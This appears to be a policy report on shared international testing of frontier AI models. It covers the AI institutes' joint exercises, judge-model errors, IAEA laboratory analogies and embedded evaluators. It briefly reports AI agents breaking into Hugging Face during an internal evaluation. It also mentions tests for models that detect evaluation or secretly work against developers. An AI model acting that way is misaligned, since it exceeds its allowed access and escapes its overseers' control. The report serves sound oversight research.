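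The EU already had the institutions to support a single authority. Its regulations apply directly in every member state, and the Court of Justice can review the AI Office's decisions, so a provider doesn't have to fight the same case in 27 national courts. The common budget pays for the office, so a poorer member state gets the same determination as a richer one without buying computers or hiring evaluators. If states without a common court set up a similar body by treaty, each government could still decide whether to act on the body's findings. The states would also have to agree on who pays, and any large contributor could threaten to withdraw its money after an unwelcome finding.

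A country outside the EU could instead use the EU's classification. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the class and keep it up to date, so another government could write a law that applies to every model on that list. A country with no evaluators would then have a usable classification at almost no cost.

But the list would omit models that companies offer only outside the EU. The borrowing country would also have no say when the Commission changed the threshold, and no right to see the confidential evidence behind a decision. If a provider challenged the classification in that country's courts, the list might be the government's only evidence.

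## Joint AI testing by the international network of government institutes

Outside the EU, no single body can classify an AI model for several countries, but ten public bodies test models together and compare their methods through a voluntary network. Their joint exercises are some of the best public evidence of how much competent institutes can disagree about the same model.

NIST credits its own testing centre, CAISI, with founding the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the dropped word. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven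 forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. AISI listed the same ten members in July 2026 as in February, and there is no public sign that any have joined or left since.

### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | maths, reading and general knowledge | harmful requests in ten languages | AI agents: fraud and data leaks, hacking |
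| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | two for each subject, unnamed |
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| Material | three public tests | 699 English prompts and over 6,000 translations | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
| Who graded the answers | software, against known answers | one AI model, and people | two AI models, and people (fraud and leaks) |

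*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third. An agent is a model that can use tools and take actions on its own, such as reading files or sending emails.

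The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. The other nine members took part in both. The hacking strand of the third exercise still ran code that the US centre had written.

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Llama-3.1 the same set of school maths problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. Singapore's first result was 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% and the US 96.4%.

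The teams then shared their code and the model's answers. They found that the scores differed because their software had different ways of picking the final answer out of the model's text and different limits on how much the model could write. With these settings aligned, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so more than 60% of the mistakes that Singapore had first counted against the model came from the test settings. The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The two institutes' reported margins of error do not overlap, so their methods probably still differed.

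The second comparison used a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The institutes scored it with a measure called F1:

*F1* = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. A model that gives four words, three of them right, when the correct answer has six, has a *P* of 0.75, an *R* of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.6. The institutes reported the average as a percentage:

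| Institute | Examples shown | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | none | basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | four | basic | 77.5 |
| US | none | detailed, with written reasoning | 82.7 |

The results differed this time even though nobody had made a mistake. The institutes had agreed to write their instructions differently to see the effect, and the US institute had spent extra time improving its own. A legal threshold of 75 would have covered Llama-3.1 in Singapore and the US but not in the UK. Debugging can't settle such a disagreement, because the UK method measures what a model does with little help and the US method is closer to measuring what it can do.

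### When an AI model grades the answers

Software can check a maths answer, but deciding whether a reply to a harmful request is acceptable takes judgement. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another AI model as a judge. In the second and third exercises, the members compared these AI judges with human graders.

In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%. The most common cause was a reply that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Some errors were cruder. In one French test, the model had instructions to keep the password "Delta012" secret. When asked for it, the model said that it couldn't reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge found that the model had kept the secret.

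Agents were harder to grade because the judge had to follow a series of actions. One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. On a set of 156 tasks, 28% is about 44 disagreements. If the judge had been too lenient in all of them, it would have rated the agent 28 percentage points safer than people did. Some errors were too strict and offset lenient ones, but in most languages the judges were more lenient than people.

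These rates don't show exactly how often the judge models were wrong, because people also disagreed with one another. Graders disagreed on whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some gave a verdict even in doubtful cases, while others marked the task as impossible to assess. In the second exercise, a single person assessed all the Farsi replies. Even so, an institute that used a judge model without checking it could report a very different result from one that used people.

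Human graders passed the better of the two agents on 33% to 57% of the fraud and leak tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 14% to 35%. On the harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it refused, and on some of them if it couldn't use its tools, so these pass rates reflect more than how often the agents did harm. Each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so chance could move a score near 46%, the better agent's average, by about eight points in either direction. The scores are therefore too imprecise to rank most of the languages.

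### Translation

Translating a test can change what it measures. Canada's institute translated and assessed the Cantonese prompts in the second exercise. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, and the test treated the request as an attempt to violate copyright, but the poem's copyright in Canada had expired at the start of 2016. A model that helped would fail the test without helping anyone break Canadian law. One of the two models also answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, so the evaluators learned little about its safety in Cantonese.

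To test agents, the members also had to translate parts of about 1,000 software tools. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent searched for someone who didn't exist. The members checked the translations by hand but couldn't test every function. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that uneven translation made the safety results less reliable.

In the second exercise, Vij and colleagues attributed over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to bad tests. The models generally did somewhat worse outside English, though on privacy they did worse in English than in some other languages.

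### Settings and tools in the hacking tests

The hacking strand of the third exercise was the most systematic attempt to find out which settings matter. The British, European and Australian teams began with the same setup and changed one setting at a time, using two sets of tasks, Cybench and InterCode.

Most changes had little effect. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference, perhaps because the remaining tool could do much of what the removed one did. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The choice of test mattered most, because both models did far worse on Cybench than on InterCode. Two governments that used different tasks could therefore disagree more about a model than two that used the same tasks with different settings.

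Results also varied when a model repeated the same task. Each model tried every task ten times. On InterCode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. With only one attempt per task, the result on about half of the tasks would have depended partly on chance. Five attempts reduced the uncertainty, but ten were not much better than five.

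The test computers also had faults. On 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the models ran into problems such as missing files. UK AISI notes that these tasks could still be solved in other ways, but that the faults may have lowered the scores.

The teams also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that a higher temperature hurt the model they call E and had no effect on F. UK AISI's summary of the same exercise swaps the two models. The full report is more likely to be right, so a reader with only the summary would probably have adjusted the wrong model. The full report includes the detailed results and a possible explanation for them. The teams had limited F to choosing among the most likely next words, which may have protected it from the extra randomness.

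The finding about token limits is already out of date for stronger models, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in 2026. UK AISI had warned that more capable models might behave differently. The exercise is therefore a better guide to what evaluators should check than to which settings they should use.

### The guide of July 2026

The members turned some of these lessons into written advice. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July they published their first full guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Evaluators who follow it first write down why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure, then choose an existing test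 that fits.

The evaluator then divides the questions into three groups: a handful for trying things out, 70% to 80% for improving the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This keeps the evaluator from adjusting the instructions to the questions that count, which would inflate the result. The percentages are a starting point and can work badly for small tests. If a test has 100 questions and 25 are left for the final score, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The guide recommends calculating in advance how many questions are needed.

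Other advice addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should compare a judge model's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. They should run each question several times, keep full records, and check for cheating and for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested. Published results should include the settings, including the temperature, the reasoning effort and whether the safeguards were on.

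The guide standardises what evaluators disclose much more than what they do. It calls for scoring every model by the same rules, but lets the instructions and settings vary with the purpose of the test, and it sets no temperature or token limit. The British and American institutes could both follow it and still report reading scores nine points apart, though their disclosures would let a reader see why. This flexibility is reasonable for research, but a law that sets a threshold would need a single method.

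Much of what a government would need for a classification decision is outside the guide's scope. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, build a new test or test a model's safeguards. It has no section on translation, although the members had agreed in February that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. It also refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, a year after the members had studied those problems together. AISI says the members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

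The members have not agreed on what an evaluator with little money should do first, or on whether it is good practice to run a cheaper version of a test with less computing power. Poorer governments most need answers to these two questions.

### Comparison with a proficiency test

The network's exercises have no answer key like the one in an OPCW proficiency test. Each maths problem has a correct answer, but no one knows what score Llama-3.1 should get. If all three institutes had used the same faulty software, they would have agreed on a wrong score and had no reason to look for the error.

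There is also no penalty for a poor result. The network doesn't grade its members and can't approve or suspend them. Unlike with a chemical laboratory, a bank or ministry can't look up whether a particular institute is competent.

Only the first exercise really compared institutes, and it covered only three of the ten. In the second exercise and the main part of the third, Singapore ran the central tests and the other members translated, graded or analysed. Japan and Australia each repeated the second exercise in one language, and France and South Korea ran their own variations in the third. This division of labour made large exercises possible, but it provides almost no evidence on whether most members could run an evaluation alone.

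A strict test would also have had drawbacks. The teams found the fault in Singapore's maths score because they opened their code and records to each other, whereas laboratories in a proficiency test have to work alone. Institutes that might lose their standing would also have been less willing to share an embarrassing first result. Joint debugging was probably the better way to learn in such a new science, but it doesn't show outsiders whose findings they can trust.

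### What Kenya gains

Kenya is the network's only African member. It was not one of the three testers in the first exercise, which found that Llama-3.1 did much worse in Swahili than in English. In the second, the two models' rates of acceptable replies in Swahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories of harm. A Kenyan ministry choosing a model for a public service would want to know which one did better, but the published report doesn't identify it because the members agreed to keep each model's results anonymous.

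By the third exercise, Kenya was doing a wider range of work. It wrote ten of the fraud tasks (about one in eight), on topics including phishing and impersonation, along with the tools an agent needed to attempt them. Kenya also translated and graded tasks and helped to analyse the hacking results. Its staff gained experience of tests that the country might not have been able to organise by itself, and early contact with the people who write the guidance.

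The network also gained from having speakers of Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, because the judge models were least reliable in those languages. Cheap automatic grading therefore works worst where money for human graders may be scarcest. However much computing power a British institute had, it would still need Swahili speakers to find out whether a model is safe in Swahili.

Other members ran the tests in these exercises, and Kenya has published no evaluation of its own, so the exercises don't show that it can now evaluate a frontier model. A small institute can add to its skills by working with outside experts. Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including a university institute and a security company, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya could do the same with its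 universities, and the British and Singaporean testing software is free. But the other African governments aren't members of the network and can only read what it publishes.

### No treaty and no right of access

No treaty gives the network a mandate. It can't require a developer to hand over a model, and its findings don't determine a model's legal classification. The European Commission, which is a member, can do both, but its powers come from EU law, not from its membership.

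The network's first two joint testing exercises used only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The third included some closed models, but the members have not reported testing any model together before its release. This would be a serious limitation for a joint body meant to warn governments about a new danger.

Membership doesn't stop one country from restricting another member's access either. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities considered them secure. The US reversed this in October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which describes the instruction as a request. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had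 lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The UK was the network's coordinator at the time and has the best-funded institute in it. It regained its access by negotiating directly with Washington, which Kenya would find much harder.

### What the members want

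AISI presents the network's work as a way to build trust in AI and help people adopt it across borders. In February 2026 NIST described the American centre's aims in more national terms, writing that the centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

Like every government, the US pursues its own interests in international bodies, and NIST is open about this. The US has considerable influence on the network's methods, even though it didn't take part in the two later exercises. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and the July guide builds on a draft that NIST had already written. A government that wants to regulate American companies therefore has reason to check whether the common methods suit its own purposes, even though NIST's draft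 may have been the best one available.

Some outsiders want to connect the network to more countries. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking its members' work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 UN member states established. Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, argues that this could give more of the world a say in what evaluators measure and how. It would also bring in China, which the US centre may not accept while it sees the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

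## Could shared international testing fill the gap?

The members of the AI institutes' network test models together, but no treaty obliges any of them to act on another's findings. Shared international testing would go further by having several states rely on tests done by a common body or an approved network. Officials at a port without a laboratory could then learn as much about a drum of liquid as officials at a port with a good laboratory. A ministry without evaluators could learn as much about an AI model as the British government can.

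### Four designs

Governments could build one central laboratory, approve a network of national laboratories, agree to recognise one another's findings, or pay into a fund that helps states build their own capacity. The table shows how each design would typically work, although a treaty could assign the roles differently.

| Design | Who holds the item | Who decides | Who pays | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
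| Central laboratory | The laboratory, or the owner under its supervision | The treaty body that runs the laboratory | All members, in agreed shares | A state or the owner, to a panel or court under the treaty |
| Approved network | Laboratories that a central office chooses | The central office, using their reports | Each state for its own laboratory, all members for the office | A state or the owner, by asking for analysis in another laboratory |
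| Mutual recognition | The state that tests first | That state, and the others accept its finding | That state, or the company that wants the finding | The owner, usually in the courts of the state that tested |
| Capacity fund | Each state | Each state, under its own law | Donors at first, then the state | The owner, in national courts |

A central laboratory gives every member state the same answer, and poor states don't need to hire their own chemists. The EU's AI Office does something close to this for AI models in 27 states. But a single laboratory can become a bottleneck, and its mistakes affect every member at once. A network of approved laboratories, such as the OPCW's, spreads the work and lets laboratories check each other's results, but only states that can afford a good laboratory can take part in the testing.

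Mutual recognition is cheap because it needs no new institution, but it rewards companies for finding the most lenient tester. Suppose ten states recognise one another's findings on AI models. Nine would place a model in a controlled class, but the tenth, which uses a poor test harness, would not. If the developer takes the model to the tenth state, it falls outside the class in all ten states instead of just one. To prevent this, the states would have to check one another's evaluators first, which would turn the arrangement into something like an approved network.

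An early American plan included one element of mutual recognition. In the company announcement *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI said that developers could test a model once and choose to share the results with the institutes' network. But no institute promised to accept the results, and a developer that disliked a score could keep it private.

A capacity fund is slow. Algeria's laboratory needed ten years of help to win OPCW designation and lost it within twenty months. But the fund is the only one of the four designs that helps officers notice suspicious items, which matters because distant experts, as with reachback in customs, can't test a consignment that nobody flags.

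### How the IAEA shares laboratory work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors take small samples of nuclear material and collect environmental samples, often by wiping cotton cloths across surfaces in a plant. A central laboratory and a network of approved laboratories test the samples. A few particles of uranium on a cloth can show that the plant has enriched uranium further than the state declared.

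According to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, an undated conference paper, the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples. It can handle no more than 20% of the environmental samples, so selected national laboratories analyse the rest.

The agency labels these samples with codes, so an analyst doesn't know which country a cloth came from and can't skew the result to help or harm that country. It can send cloths from the same place to more than one laboratory. It also sends laboratories samples whose contents it already knows, to check whether their measurements are still accurate. The laboratories only report what they measured. The agency's staff compare the measurements with what the state declared, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether the state has broken its obligations.

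Using several laboratories helps only if the agency has a good rule for disagreements. Suppose each laboratory detects enriched uranium in 90% of the samples that contain it and wrongly reports it in 3% of clean ones. If the laboratories' errors are independent, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory decides | 90% | 3% |
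| Two laboratories must agree | 81% | 0.09% |
| Either of two laboratories is enough | 99% | 5.9% |
| A third laboratory settles disagreements | 97.2% | 0.26% |

The last rule beats a single laboratory on both measures. The third laboratory would have to analyse only about 6% of the clean samples and 18% of the others. But the benefit depends on the laboratories' errors being independent. If an inspector contaminates the cloths, all three laboratories will detect uranium that was never in the plant.

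Repeated analysis also takes capacity that the network may lack. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* reported that the number of environmental samples had doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the number of laboratories had hardly grown. The national laboratories had to take at least 480 of the 600 samples, so sending each of those to two laboratories would mean at least 960 analyses. The network then had 25 laboratories in 12 member states and the European Commission, though its size may have changed since.

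So the nuclear system, like the OPCW's, depends on laboratories in a small group of countries. IAEA has a much broader network, but its purpose is to measure radioactivity in the environment, for instance after an accident. IAEA's *Analytical Laboratories for the Measurement of Environmental Radioactivity (ALMERA) Network Membership List* (2026) included 201 laboratories in 90 countries in March, plus two of the agency's own. According to IAEA, governments nominate the members. A nomination is easier to get than approval for safeguards work, which probably explains some of the difference in size. It also gives other states less evidence of the laboratory's quality.

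Rival countries share a network for detecting nuclear tests. In *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network*, Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues list the laboratories that analyse radioactive particles for signs of a nuclear explosion, whose hosts include the United States, Russia, Israel and South Africa. Certified laboratories take proficiency tests and analyse quality control samples, and the system provides for corrective action. American and Soviet scientists worked together even before the Cold War ended. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a 1988 experiment in which both countries tested seismic methods for checking a treaty that limited the size of nuclear tests.

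An AI network could copy only some of this. A code wouldn't hide a model's origin for long, because an experienced evaluator can often recognise a company's model from its answers. Nobody can prepare a quality control model with a known level of hacking ability, either. But a second opinion would be easier to get, because the developer would only have to keep the version that the first evaluator tested and give another evaluator access to it.

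### Proposals for shared AI testing

Some researchers want an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a gradual route to one. National institutes would first evaluate models at home and learn where they need common standards. They would then work on these standards through their international network, while political summits settled general policy. Shared safeguards and monitoring by the new agency would grow out of this cooperation.

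This route has the advantage of starting with existing bodies, and the network's joint exercises and July 2026 guide fit the plan. But two years of cooperation on methods have not produced a shared authority.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. It is a complete draft treaty that researchers published in November 2025 and no government has adopted. It would limit how much computing power members may use for training and create a Coalition Technical Body to monitor them. Under Article XIII, this body could require evaluations of any model that a member had declared and trained within the limits. Other members would get no access to the model unless its owner agreed. The body's director-general could share details with them, or with the public, if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from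 AI.

According to the draft's notes, the reviews are meant to keep the body informed about the state of AI. For example, it could learn what abilities a given amount of training compute now produces, or that a new way of prompting makes an old model much better at a critical test. That possibility is a good reason to retest old models, which few laws require. But the draft offers little to a state without evaluators, which would have to accept the body's conclusions without seeing the model or, in most cases, the details.

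Other researchers have studied how to catch states that cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verification and enforcement should make a banned training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long, so that a one-month run would take over eight years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, reviews ways to combine such checks and warns that researchers have examined few of the practical questions in detail. These papers are mostly about secret training, but cheating could also undermine shared testing, because a developer could show the testers one model and sell another to which their findings don't apply.

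The UN's scientific panel on AI reviews research but doesn't test models, so linking it with the institutes' network, as Finlay proposes, would not give the UN its own laboratory to test them.

### Embedded evaluators

The proposal with the most practical results came from a company, Anthropic. Its head, Dario Amodei, had already called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps for slowing AI development enough to make it safe. First, companies would give outside "embedded evaluators" ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic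 governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The embedded evaluators would report incidents, help assess models during training, and check whether a company follows its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company chooses and invites its own evaluators.

Anthropic immediately committed to this first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September in which AI companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

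Negotiating the details was harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

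On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

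OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements at the two companies differ a great deal:

| Evaluator and company | Task | Length | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results | – | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological part of a risk report | – | Needs approval to publish |
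| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months | OpenAI must confirm what its staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
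| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that the pilots are short, that evaluators can talk only to certain staff, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar points, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The best evidence comes from Transluce, one of the evaluators, which states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and expects broader access in early 2027.

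Money could also compromise the evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year each. That yearly figure is twenty times the budget of the US government's testing centre. But Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

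In November Amodei turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would also limit the speed of AI development. By the start of December 2026, the various plans had reached these stages:

| Stage | Plans |
|---|---|
| Proposed | An agency modelled on the IAEA; the draft treaty's technical body; a link between the institutes' network and the UN panel; Amodei's law |
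| Promised | Outside auditors under the White House Accord; employee-like access at OpenAI; Transluce's broader assessment in 2027 |
| Operating | METR's work inside Anthropic; SecureBio's review; the institutes' joint exercises |

None of the arrangements now operating gives a government a legal basis for relying on a finding. Embedded evaluators could still help a future shared system, because people inside a company can check that the model being tested is the one the company intends to release. But these evaluators are private organisations, and a foreign ministry has no right to answers from them.

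The case for shared AI testing rests on five premises, and shared testing has to be narrower wherever one of them is weak.

### Most states cannot evaluate frontier models

There is little public evidence that any government outside the UK and the US can evaluate a frontier model on its own. This shortage of expertise might end if AI agents soon do most of an evaluator's work, because a poor country could then rent the expertise it lacks.

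Experience in 2026 doesn't yet support this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, their report acknowledged that these agents were much less reliable than human researchers and had much worse judgement. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An expert can correct some of these mistakes, but a ministry without experts may not notice them. The premise therefore holds for now, although it could weaken quickly as the agents improve.

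### States can trust a finding that others made

A state that hosts testers can influence what they test and publish. China is already suspicious of American plans for AI safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. China would be unlikely to accept a finding from the American centre.

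The nuclear networks offer a partial answer, since a finding is more convincing when laboratories in rival states agree on it. But sending out a frontier model is much riskier for an American company than sending out a cloth or a vial. Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A shared AI network would probably begin with allies, who already trust one another's findings more than most states do.

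Even a neutral evaluator has to work with an immature science. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the test setting. States can rely much more safely on a shared finding that a model has a dangerous ability than on a finding that it lacks one, because a low score may only reflect a poor test setup.

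### Developers and their governments will grant access

Both have strong reasons to refuse. A model's weights are valuable and easy to copy, and anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. Even evaluators who only send questions could collect the answers and use them to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. The home government may also worry about security, as the American restriction on sharing models with the UK's institute showed.

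But testers can evaluate a model without holding its weights. They can work on the developer's premises, as METR does at Anthropic, or the owner can keep the model and run it under supervision. The United States and Britain have also tested new models together before release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional safety treaty, cites their 2024 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

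Testing on the developer's computers protects the weights but exposes the test questions. The EU can order a provider not to record them, but a voluntary network can't. The network could hold back some questions for each new model, though it would then have to write more, or give different questions to different evaluators so that one leak doesn't spoil the whole test.

This premise is the weakest for most countries. The 2024 tests needed the consent of American companies, and the United States and the UK are close allies. If access still depends on goodwill, a shared system will give most states only what the developers and their governments choose to release. A treaty could require access, but the United States would have to sign it. In September, President Trump rejected even a slowdown of AI development.

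### Results arrive before the model changes

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late, because companies use models internally long before release and a model could already do serious harm then. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal evaluation.

Frequent releases cause another problem. Suppose a test takes *t* weeks and starts on the day of release, and the developer replaces the model every *T* weeks. States then have a finding about the current model for this share of the time:

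1 − *t* / *T*

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so *T*, the time between versions, may be about 13 weeks. With a six-week test, states would have a current finding about 54% of the time. A four-month assessment would end after the next version had appeared.

Testers can avoid most of this delay by starting before release. If they begin the six-week test six weeks early, states have a finding on release day. They could also repeat only the most important tests for each small update and save the full assessment for major new models. Both depend on access, so a shared body without a right to see unreleased models would usually deliver its findings late. Those findings could still be useful for open-weight models, which people may use for years after release.

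### A technical finding can settle a legal class

A score doesn't determine whether a law covers a model. Honest testers can put the same model on different sides of a threshold, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Governments also define classes of controlled models for different reasons, which may range from fear of attacks on their banks to concern about biological weapons.

It seems better to separate the measurement from the decision, as the IAEA does, than to fix a single binding test protocol by treaty, because the protocol would soon become outdated. The shared body would report a precise result, such as how often a named version of a model completed a certain attack, with which harness and how many tokens. Each government, or a common authority like the European Commission, would then apply its own definition. A law could also make such a finding create a presumption that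 the model belongs to the controlled class, which the developer could contest.

A report may achieve little, though, if the ministry that receives it has no power to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may likewise achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. Some states would need new laws before they could use shared testing at all.

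Countries relying on shared tests would also need evidence that holds up on appeal. If a developer challenges a classification in Nairobi, the court may ask for the test records and the evaluator's testimony. But the owner may call the records trade secrets, and the evaluator may work for a foreign government or be bound by a confidentiality agreement. A treaty on shared testing would therefore have to specify which records the testers must hand over, and let judges examine the most sensitive ones in private.
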